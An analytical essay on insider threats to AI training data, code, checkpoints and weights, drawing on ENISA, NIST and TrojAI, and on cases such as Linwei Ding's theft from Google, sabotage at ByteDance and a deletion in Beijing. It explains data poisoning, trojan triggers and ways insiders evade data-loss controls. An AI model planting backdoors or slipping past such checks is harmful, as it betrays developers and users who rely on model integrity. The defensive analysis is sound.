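# Insider threats to AI training data and pipelines

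## Who counts as an insider, and what an insider can reach

An insider threat is the risk that someone trusted with access to an organisation's systems will harm the organisation, deliberately or by mistake. In a company that builds artificial intelligence, that access extends to the training data, the code used to train the model on it, and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it does). The training pipeline is the whole sequence of data, code, machines and people that turns raw data into a released model. An insider may be a researcher with full access to a computing cluster or a contractor who sorts photographs into categories.

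*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a threat landscape from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists insiders as one of seven groups that might harm AI systems. The others are cybercriminals, states, terrorists, hacktivists, unskilled attackers who run other people's scripts, and business competitors. The report counts employees and contractors as insiders if they have access to the organisation's networks, and divides them by intent. A malicious insider might steal or sabotage the dataset that a company's AI depends on, while a non-malicious insider might accidentally corrupt it.

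The agency's list of threats follows the same division. It sorts 74 threats into eight categories: nefarious activity or abuse; eavesdropping, interception and hijacking; physical attacks; unintentional damage; failures or malfunctions; outages; disasters; and legal threats. These categories describe how harm happens, regardless of who causes it, so insiders have no category of their own and a threat can appear in more than one category. Ten appear under both nefarious activity and unintentional damage.

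"Manipulation of labelled data" is one of the ten. Someone deletes labels, adds spurious examples or changes enough labels to shift the model's boundary between classes. The entry under unintentional damage describes the same events with the words "by mistake" added. For "reducing data accuracy", which covers direct changes to data and the mixing of good datasets with poor ones, the two descriptions are identical. Yet ENISA marks the malicious version as a danger to both integrity and availability and the accidental version as a danger to integrity alone. It gives no reason, and it is hard to think of one, since the same change does the same damage to a dataset whatever the motive. A third example, "label manipulation or weak labelling", also appears under failures or malfunctions.

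The entry called "insider threat" is narrower than its name suggests. It covers AI designers and developers who deliberately expose data and models, out of revenge or for extortion. Accidental exposure by the same people falls under "misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system", and sabotage by insiders is spread across other entries.

The ENISA document is a limited guide to insiders, whom it discusses in only three sentences. According to a footnote, its list of actors is not ranked by likelihood, so the list can't be cited as evidence that insiders are a greater danger than criminals or states. In its model of how organisations build AI, ENISA also assumes that the data sources are already secure. This rules out tampering by the person who gathers the data, even though the agency's own entry on data poisoning lists legitimate access as one of the two ways an attacker can reach the data.

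The groups of actors also overlap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes states that recruit insiders at US technology companies or use stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get their own people into remote jobs. Someone hired this way works for a foreign state and is also an insider for as long as the job lasts.

The official US definitions collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) also treat "access" broadly, covering information, networks, buildings, equipment and personnel. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency adds an insider's "special understanding" of the organisation, which they can retain after their password is cancelled. The paper also applies these definitions to AI models that now have their own access, whereas ENISA's term covers only people.

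### The training pipeline, stage by stage

Security specialists classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality (only authorised people can see the material), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it) or availability (it is there when someone needs it). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses nearly the same categories for attacks on machine learning, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. ENISA divides the life of an AI system into twelve phases and places data scientists and developers in eleven of them, so one job title can give access to almost everything. Six stages matter most for what an insider can reach: collection and labelling, cleaning, training code, checkpoints, fine-tuning and release.

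Collection brings in data from outside, in batches or as a continuous stream, and people or programs then label it, marking a photograph as "cat" or a message as "spam". Anyone who handles the incoming data may be able to copy it, which breaches confidentiality if it contains medical records or private messages. Deleting records harms availability, and so does adding them. ENISA describes an attack in which someone adds random samples to a labelled dataset until no model trained on it can compute anything meaningful.

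Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which someone deliberately adds or changes training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. NIST describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels, so someone who only collects images can still poison a dataset. Recorded permissions also do not always match what people can actually reach. ENISA points out that when a group with the right to update a dataset becomes a member of many other groups, it is difficult to check who has inherited which rights.

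Poisoning can also plant a trojan, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) defines as a backdoor that makes a neural network behave in a specific way when it meets a specific trigger. The trigger is an input, such as a rare phrase or a patch in an image. *TrojAI*, IARPA's short public summary of the research programme behind that definition, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. It works correctly on pictures without the patch, so ordinary tests don't reveal the trojan. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice the failures.

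TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. From 2020 it funded teams to detect trojans in finished models, and from 2022 it also funded work on removing them. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and scored the teams' software in competitive rounds.

After the data are collected, engineers clean them by correcting inconsistencies, removing noise, disguising personal details and converting everything into numbers. An insider at this stage can do harm by removing data. For example, a slightly stricter filter might discard most of the pictures taken at night, and an auditor would find no false record in what remains. ENISA lists deliberately created scarcity of data as a threat to availability. It also warns of schema poisoning, in which someone alters the template that describes how the data are organised, so that the programs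 that read it go wrong or never receive a field they need. Engineers can also breach confidentiality through carelessness, since they must handle personal details before disguising them.

The training code determines how the model learns from the cleaned data. NIST treats control of source code as a separate capability from control of data, and it includes control of the random number generator and third-party libraries that the code uses. An attacker who controls the code can plant a trojan even if every training example is sound. Reese and colleagues describe a less common variant, the architecture backdoor, which is built into the model's design, for instance through a tampered activation function (the formula that sets how strongly each unit of the network responds).

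Smaller changes may serve a saboteur better. Hyper-parameters are settings such as the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. The model cannot learn them from the data, so developers set them by hand or with an automatic search. ENISA says that hard-to-detect changes to hyper-parameters "would make an ideal insider attack". This is plausible because a bad setting looks like bad judgement. A saboteur can also target the validation set, which is data that developers hold back to check progress. Some developers stop training when errors on this set begin to rise, so tampering with it can end the training too soon. These changes harm integrity, while a change that crashes the run or wastes computing time harms availability. Training runs have been sabotaged in practice. The code is also valuable enough to steal, and former employees of several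 companies have done so.

A long training run periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so that a crash does not erase all the work. An insider could delete these backups or alter them. Someone who can alter them has no need to poison the data, because, as Reese and colleagues note, direct access to the weights is enough to insert a trojan. The greatest risk at this stage is copying, because a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. *AI Security Priorities* lists insiders among the most significant risks of weight theft, says the weights could be worth billions of dollars, and cites advice from the research institute RAND to reduce the number of people with access.

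According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Thefts may still have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company that does notice a theft also has reasons to keep quiet. The report adds that a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push the developer to deploy the model safely.

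Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, to make it follow instructions or suit a particular customer. A hundred altered examples make up a far larger share of this dataset than of the original training data. Fine-tuning a language model also adds insiders, because developers employ people to compare and rate the model's answers. Reese and colleagues include those ratings among the data that an attacker can poison. Integrity is the main concern, but fine-tuning data may include a customer's private documents, which puts confidentiality at risk too. Availability matters less because a spoiled run of this size is usually cheap to repeat. IARPA also warns that trojans planted in the original model could persist through this kind of retraining.

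At release, engineers put the model on the servers or devices where other people will use it. A person with the right to update those machines can swap the approved model for another. ENISA lists that swap as both an abuse and an error, and either one damages confidentiality and integrity. Shutting the service down harms availability. A trojan planted at any earlier stage also begins to matter at release. NIST observes that backdoor attacks, unlike the others in the literature, require control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. The insider who planted the trojan may have left the company by then, but the trigger still has to appear in the model's input, either by chance or because someone puts it there.

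### The advantage of legitimate access

An outsider could in principle do the same damage at each of these stages, but would first have to get past the company's defences and find the valuable material. An insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems, so no elaborate intrusion is needed. Reese and colleagues argue that this legitimate access to sensitive systems and data lowers the barriers to inserting triggers, poisoning training sets or stealing weights.

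It is hard to dispute that insiders have this opportunity, but that is not evidence of how often they act on it. TrojAI did not study insiders experimentally. Its teams examined finished models, assuming that a third party had trained them and that the buyer could not see how. About two of the final report's nearly 400 pages discuss insiders, and Reese and colleagues concede that many of their examples look like theft of intellectual property rather than attacks on models. They also write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild.

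Insiders also have a disadvantage, because their employer knows their names and their accounts can leave traces in the logs. How much this helps the employer depends on whether the logs are reliable. ENISA notes that accountability may suffer when integrity is compromised, because it becomes harder to match actions to the people responsible.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes what companies should disclose about the models they use in-house. It reports that even leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service. The paper recommends that companies send the details of their insider defences mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit them if they were published.

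### One dataset, two explanations

Suppose a delivery company has 50,000 photographs of parcels and wants a model that spots the damaged ones. One labeller, whether deliberately or by accident, marks 500 dented parcels as undamaged. That is 1 per cent of the photographs, but if only 5,000 of them show damage, it is 10 per cent of the examples of damage that the model should learn from.

A haulage firm might have paid the labeller to hide its breakages, or the labeller might have taken "damaged" in the instructions to mean "torn open" and passed the dents in good faith. The dataset is the same in both cases, and training on it with the same code, settings and random numbers should produce the same model, with the same tendency to overlook dents. ENISA's taxonomy lists "manipulation of labelled data" under both nefarious activity and unintentional damage.

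This ambiguity extends to the definition of a trojan. If all 500 parcels carry the haulage firm's logo, the model may learn to pass dented parcels whenever the logo is in view. That behaviour is a trojan, with the logo as its trigger, if the labeller was bribed. If the labeller just happened to be working through that firm's parcels, the same behaviour is only a fault, because nobody put it there on purpose. Reese and colleagues similarly found in their own tests that when a network consistently gets one category wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it contains a trojan or was badly trained.

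An investigator has to look outside the dataset to tell whether the labeller misunderstood the instructions or took a bribe. If other labellers with the same instructions also passed dented parcels, that suggests the instructions were at fault. Payments or messages from the haulage firm suggest a bribe. A provenance record shows who changed which label and when, but not why. In either case, the company first corrects the 500 labels and retrains the model. If the labeller misunderstood, the company then rewrites the instructions and checks the work of everyone who followed them. If the labeller was bribed, it withdraws their access and checks everything they worked on, including labels nobody had doubted.

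## Theft by employees at Tesla, Google and Yahoo

Reese and colleagues cite three cases of alleged theft by engineers. In 2019 former Tesla engineers were accused of stealing the code for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and taking it to a new job with a Chinese company. Yahoo sued an engineer, Qian Sang, alleging that he used his access to critical systems and confidential information to take hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets to start his own company in China.

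The Tesla and Yahoo cases are weak evidence. Reese and colleagues present both as accusations and don't say how either company noticed the copying or how either dispute ended. The evidence against Ding is much stronger, because a jury heard it over an 11-day trial and the judge reviewed the verdict afterwards.

### How Ding copied Google's documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year.

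The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the jury found the engineer had stolen. The documents described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large AI models, including its Tensor Processing Units (chips that Google builds for AI), its systems of graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They also described a network card that Google designed to speed up communication inside those supercomputers. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia's chips.

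By about June 2022, a month after the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint, citing KQED, identifies the company as Rongshu and says he was taking part in investor meetings by around December. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his involvement with either company. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

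Google's data loss prevention software, which is supposed to detect confidential material leaving the network, did not flag these uploads. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, prosecutors alleged that Ding evaded it by moving the text into another program and changing its format before uploading it.

In December 2023 Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. Google's investigators noticed a further upload to a private account that month but accepted his explanation.

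Ding gave himself away by looking for investors. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). The company was Zhisuan, and the conference's host was MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Google's security staff then reviewed surveillance footage. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* recounts from the indictment that they saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

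Google suspended his network access, locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads, according to a news digest, Newser's *Feds*. The first upload was by then 19 months old. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and later obtained a warrant for his personal accounts.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. Reese and colleagues date the charge to 2022, the year the uploads began. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced a second indictment in February 2025, with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

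Reports disagree about how much he took, partly because the official figures changed during the case. Prosecutors cited more than 500 confidential files in 2024, and the 2025 indictment raised this to more than 1,000. After the trial, the Justice Department cited more than 2,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* gives a lower figure of over 100 documents containing Google's proprietary technology. These numbers are compatible, since a file may run to many pages and a confidential file need not contain a trade secret. But some reports confuse the units. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports the 2,000 pages as 2,000 documents in its text and 2,000 secrets in its headline.

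### Theft and economic espionage

Ding's defence rested largely on the argument that the documents were not trade secrets. The owner of a trade secret must, among other things, keep it secret and take reasonable steps to protect it. Thousands of Google employees could open these documents, and Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that the company "chose openness over security", as The Hacker News reports. The argument has some force because AI companies do share technical documents widely among their engineers, but a document open to thousands of colleagues can still be unknown to competitors. The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

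His lawyers also described the material as personal notes he had made to remember his work. According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. The lack of such evidence did not defeat the theft charges, which do not require that the secrets be sold or handed over.

Trade secret theft and economic espionage both involve taking a trade secret, but espionage also requires that the person intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. An engineer who copies chip designs only to enrich his own start-up commits theft, whereas copying them so that a foreign ministry can build a supercomputer is economic espionage. The maximum penalty for each count of espionage is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for theft.

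Before the trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused because the statute does not require a foreign government to be involved.

Prosecutors therefore had to prove what Ding intended or knew. They pointed to presentations in which he cited China's national policies on AI, and to evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In late 2023 he also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the schemes that encourage skilled people to move to China. He wrote in his application that he planned to help the country reach an international level of computing power.

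On 20 August 2026 Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions but left his seven theft convictions in place. Mint quotes him as writing that no rational jury could conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to the talent plan months after that period, so the application is good evidence of what he wanted by late 2023 but much weaker evidence of what he wanted when he copied the files.

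Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), point out this problem of timing in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* and add that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Atkins (2026) reports in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the outcome to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding was working for China. Prosecutors had to prove less than that, because an engineer acting alone could still have intended to benefit the Chinese state.

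### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). The defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Ding had already lost his career and might be removed from the United States. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

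At the hearing the judge called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". This is hard to reconcile with his August ruling, which used the word "disorganized". Perhaps "systematic" referred to the year of steady uploading and "disorganized" to Ding's vague plans for the material. The judge rejected home confinement as too light for the offence and too weak a deterrent.

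The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law from early 2023 against the theft of US trade secrets. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

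The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given it seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing. The firm wants the sanctions lifted, and China's commerce ministry also objected to them.

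The sanctions add little to the evidence of the theft, because the State Department did not have to prove its claims to a jury. In practice, they will probably affect MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, because Ding's lawyers had told the court before his sentencing that Zhisuan was defunct.

### What was copied, and what might have stopped it

Nobody in these three cases is reported to have taken a model's weights or a training dataset, although ENISA's example of what a malicious insider might do is dataset theft. The Tesla and Yahoo accusations concern code. Ding's documents would help a competitor build the machines that train a model, and prosecutors said the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process". He would still have needed the chips, the data and the money for a training run.

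There is no report of anyone altering a model either. Of the incidents that Reese and colleagues list, only the one at ByteDance, where an intern allegedly sabotaged training, involved interference with a model. They argue that even the thefts show how well placed insiders are to compromise models in future. This goes further than the evidence. Ding had permission to read documents, but someone who can read a training system's design may not be able to change its code. The thefts are good evidence that employees can get information out of a company, but they provide little evidence about whether the same employees could plant a trojan.

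Google's data loss prevention software missed the main uploads. The badge records were misleading because they registered a card, not the person carrying it. The surveillance footage and network history were reliable, but Google consulted them only after Ding had resigned, so they helped to convict him but did not prevent the theft. The alert in December 2023 was the best chance to catch him while he still worked there, but it failed because he had an explanation. Even a thorough check at that point would have come seven months after the main uploads ended.

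McConnell (2026) judges Google more favorably in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, written for the law firm BakerHostetler. He says that Google detected anomalous activity and referred the matter to law enforcement, and he presents this as a model of early detection and rapid reporting. Google may have reported the theft quickly, but it was late to detect it, and the detection depended on what Ding said in public in Beijing.

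McConnell's advice is more useful than his verdict on Google. He recommends that companies combine technical signals, such as unusual downloads and uploads to cloud accounts, with behavioural ones, such as undisclosed outside business or travel that does not fit the job. By the end of 2022 Ding had been uploading files for months, had visited Rongshu in China and was meeting its investors. Together these facts look damning, but Google may not have known about the travel or the meetings. Many honest employees also travel and back up their work, so companies that look for such combinations will wrongly suspect some of them.

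Reese and colleagues favour stricter technical limits and take Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a framework for protecting AI systems in the cloud, as their example. Its protections would not all have helped against Ding:

- Compartmentalisation gives employees only the resources that their jobs require. It could have kept Ding away from documents unrelated to his work. He worked on Google's supercomputing data centres, though, and probably needed some of what he took.
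- Zero trust means that the system keeps checking who a user is and what that user may do. This is effective against someone with a stolen password. Ding was using his own account and might have passed every check.
- Ephemeral provisioning replaces the computing environment at short intervals, which removes any changes an insider has made to it. It is a defence against tampering and cannot retrieve a copy that has already left.

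Controls on outgoing data might work better for weights than they did for documents. A large model's weights take up far more storage than 2,000 pages of text, so a limit on the amount of data leaving the network could stop someone from copying them out even if no scanner recognised the contents.

Such a limit would not stop information from leaving by another route. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. The charge is an allegation, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone had taken weights, source code or customer data. If an employee records conversations or screens on a private device, the company's network logs will contain no trace of it.

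Google found Ding because he was pitching a company to investors on the strength of his experience at Google. It might never have noticed an engineer who copied the same files and kept quiet about them. The public record therefore probably overrepresents people who took secrets to a competitor or a start-up, compared with those who passed them on privately or have not yet used them.

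## Sabotage and accidents in model training

Ding copied Google's documents, but no one has reported that he altered the originals. In two Chinese cases from 2024, insiders disrupted model training. An intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, interfered with a colleague's training jobs, and an engineer at a Beijing technology company deleted another department's models and training data. There is no sign that either man planted a trojan.

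### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, interned at ByteDance from 2021 until the company dismissed him in August 2024. That November, ByteDance explained the dismissal in a disciplinary notice to all staff. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, summarizes the notice. According to ByteDance, Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the training jobs of one of the team's research projects. The company reported him to his university and to two industry anti-fraud alliances.

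Rumours on Chinese social media had already described a much larger incident, involving more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in training) and millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* puts the rumoured losses at tens of millions. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team but no official projects or other business, TechNode reported in November 2024. The company also called claims of damage to its foundation models misleading, according to *挑战李飞飞*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

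In court, ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. The size of the claim makes rumours of much larger losses hard to believe, because although ByteDance had an obvious interest in playing down the damage in public, it had little reason to leave most of its losses out of a lawsuit.

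Companies in China rarely sue interns for so much money. A company insider told Yicai, a Chinese business news service, that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and complained to the police of defamation. The insider said ByteDance then sued because Tian did not seem to grasp how serious the matter was. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November 2024.

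The court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance wanted, and to forfeit all his wages. Bloomberg has seen a copy of the ruling, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal was still under way in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

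The date of the ruling is unclear. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) places it shortly before December 2024, when a paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is almost certainly too early, because the court had accepted the case only nine days before news of the award.

### Ten days, two months or four months

In October 2026 Tian, who had by then raised nearly $30 million for a start-up, gave his own version to Bloomberg and to a Chinese podcast. He admitted stopping another intern's program and said he had been wrong to do it. On the podcast he said this intern had been stopping other people's programs at will while the team's leaders did nothing, so he had GPT write a program that made the intern's jobs stop or freeze. He said he ran it by hand about five times in about ten days, and lost access to the company's systems soon after he was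 caught.

Tian objects to the Chinese press calling what he did "poisoning". If his description is accurate, his objection is reasonable, because stopping a job harms availability, whereas data poisoning changes what a model learns.

His explanations of his motive are harder to reconcile. He told Bloomberg that he wanted to free computing power for other researchers, but on the podcast he denied fighting over computing power. Both statements can be true only if he didn't want any of it for himself.

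After the podcast, Tian's former colleagues circulated a long document contradicting him. They say the disruption lasted four months and affected both an intern research project that used about a hundred GPUs and Goku, a video-generation project that mattered to the company's strategy. They also accuse Tian of deception over his own project, which used more than a thousand GPUs. They say the image generator he gave the team to test as its result was really PixArt, an open-source model. 杨 reported on 14 October that Tian had not responded to the document.

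ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) found that three people who signed the document had all interned at ByteDance. Two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. They were therefore in a position to know what happened, but they also have a grievance, and confirming their internships does not confirm their accusations.

ByteDance's dates, June and July, are the most credible of the three versions. The company could examine its systems, and it gave those dates to its entire staff before the case reached court. Tian has an interest in claiming a shorter period. He now says he never denied wrongdoing to the company, which contradicts what company insiders said about him in 2024. His former colleagues may be counting the time they spent looking for the cause and repeating failed runs, which would make the damage last longer than the interference.

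### The deletion in Beijing

The engineer in Beijing, whom prosecutors identify only by the surname Wang, did the damage in a single night. The fullest account comes from the prosecutors' newspaper, the *Procuratorate Daily*, and appears in 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), which calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, relies on a post by China's Supreme People's Procuratorate. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) also draws on the prosecutors' disclosure. Because these reports all rely on prosecutors, the public knows Wang's defence mainly from the prosecution's account.

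Wang joined the company in January 2024 as an algorithm engineer in a department that worked on AI-made short dramas. Between 23 July and 5 August, the department told its staff three times to move their data from an old server cluster to a new one, and said they would have no right to use the old cluster after the move. Everyone, including Wang, confirmed that they had received the message, but his old login still worked.

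At about four in the afternoon on 3 September, he used it to look for his own department's folder. He couldn't find it, so he opened the AI games department's folder instead. He tried to list its contents, gave up when the system was slow to respond, and entered a command that would delete everything in it without asking for confirmation. Then he went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes before operations staff noticed a problem, traced it to his computer and stopped the deletion.

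The folder held all the games department's development files, including several in-house models for generating 3D objects from text and for rendering images, and the data for training them. Use of the cluster's GPUs fell from full capacity to zero. The company dismissed Wang on 4 September and put the whole games department to work on recovering the files. After nearly 20 days it had restored most of them.

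An audit put the cost of the repair work at more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing power. These figures exclude the cost of the delay to the department's projects, so they probably understate what the deletion cost the company.

### Why the court rejected Wang's explanation

Wang said that he had deleted the files by mistake, because he thought from the messages that the company was abandoning the old cluster and did not know that other departments still kept data there. His account is believable for a migration. If it were true, he would be a non-malicious insider in ENISA's terms.

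Prosecutors found the explanation in messages on Wang's phone. He had agreed to use the company's machines to train models for a man called Gao, who also worked on algorithms. In one message, Wang mentioned someone who had lost a job for using company resources this way. The two men were still discussing changes to a model on the morning of the deletion. A month later, Wang told Gao that he did not know whether his next job would offer such large training resources, and that he would dare to do it again.

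From these messages and other evidence, prosecutors concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make room for the model he was running for Gao. The messages are strong evidence that he was secretly using the company's computers and had a reason to want space, but weaker evidence that he knew the files were still in use. But he had opened another department's folder before deleting its contents, so it is hard to believe he didn't know that other departments had data on the cluster. On the prosecutors' account he was a malicious insider, though he seems to have wanted disk space more than he wanted to hurt his employer.

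The timing of the evidence also helped the prosecution. Unlike Ding's application to the talent plan, Wang's messages covered the relevant period, with some sent before the deletion, some on the day and some in the month after.

Prosecutors also had to show that Wang had damaged a "computer information system", as charged. Chinese judicial guidance defines this as a system that can process data automatically. Prosecutors argued that an AI model qualifies because it combines hardware, software and data. A technical expert assigned to the case made a narrower argument based on the training system. Although the company had not yet released the models, the training system was complete and could process data continuously, and deleting the training data had stopped it from working properly. The expert's argument is easier to accept because a training system plainly processes data, while a file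 of weights does nothing until a computer runs it.

They also persuaded the court to count the computing power used for repairs as part of the company's economic loss. On 4 March 2026 the court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June.

Nobody has reported criminal charges against Tian, although TechNode noted in 2024 that ByteDance might pursue them if the evidence showed intentional damage. The two outcomes are weak evidence of which man did more harm, because Wang's case relied on a recorded deletion and an audited repair bill, while the people involved in Tian's case still disagree about how long the interference lasted.

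### Accidents at Microsoft and Anthropic

Wang's claim of a mistake failed, but real mistakes can expose or alter as much as deliberate acts. In 2023 the security company Wiz reported that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data. The researchers had posted a link so that the public could download some image-recognition models, but it opened the entire online storage account, which also contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and internal messages. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an outsider could have tampered with the models.

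The link had been public for nearly three years when Wiz found it during a search for exposed data. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said no customer data had been exposed. It then extended its automatic scans of public code to look for storage links that grant too much access or last too long.

Anthropic disclosed a training accident in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and safety. Early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, where a business using the model sets out how it should behave. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to deal with such instructions. It restored the dataset and reported that the problem was largely fixed.

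A saboteur could have left the dataset out on purpose with the same result. Tests of the model's behaviour exposed the problem, but comparing the planned list of datasets with the list actually used could have caught it before training began.

### Closing accounts and separating projects

Wang's company told him that his access had ended but did not close his account, and his login still worked four weeks after the last notice. Employers usually have a routine for closing the accounts of people who leave, but an old account is easier to overlook when an employee only moves to another cluster, as Wang did. If the company had closed the account on the day the migration ended, he could not have deleted the files, whether by mistake or on purpose.

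This would not have stopped Tian, a current intern who needed the cluster for his work. ByteDance could cut him off only once it knew what he was doing. Microsoft's link was also an access problem, although it involved no employee account. The link was set to expire in 2051. If it had been set to expire after a few weeks, it would have stopped working long before Wiz found it.

Separating projects would have helped in both Chinese cases. Wang worked on short dramas and had no evident need to delete the games department's files. If his account could have changed only his own department's folder, the command would have failed. ByteDance could have configured its cluster so that only a job's owner and a few administrators could stop it. Tian says another intern was also stopping colleagues' programs, which, if true, suggests that the team had no such rule.

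Preventing researchers from stopping one another's jobs has a drawback, because research teams share scarce GPUs and somebody has to be able to stop a job that its owner has forgotten. Giving that power to administrators slows work a little, but it also gives interns someone to complain to about computing power. Microsoft could have kept the public models in a separate storage account.

### Backups and alerts

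Good backups can make a deletion a temporary problem instead of a permanent loss. The games department recovered most of its files, but this took nearly three weeks, and prosecutors later advised the company to improve its backups, access controls, emergency response and staff training. At least one backup needs to be out of reach of the people who use the original, because a backup is of limited use if the same account can delete both. Backups can also contain sensitive data, and Microsoft's researchers exposed two of them.

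In a case like Tian's, checkpoints serve as backups. If a training run saves one every four hours, someone who stops the run five times can destroy at most 20 hours of progress, and engineers also need time to notice each stop and restart the run. On a hundred GPUs, the lost progress is up to 2,000 GPU-hours of computation, which no backup can recover.

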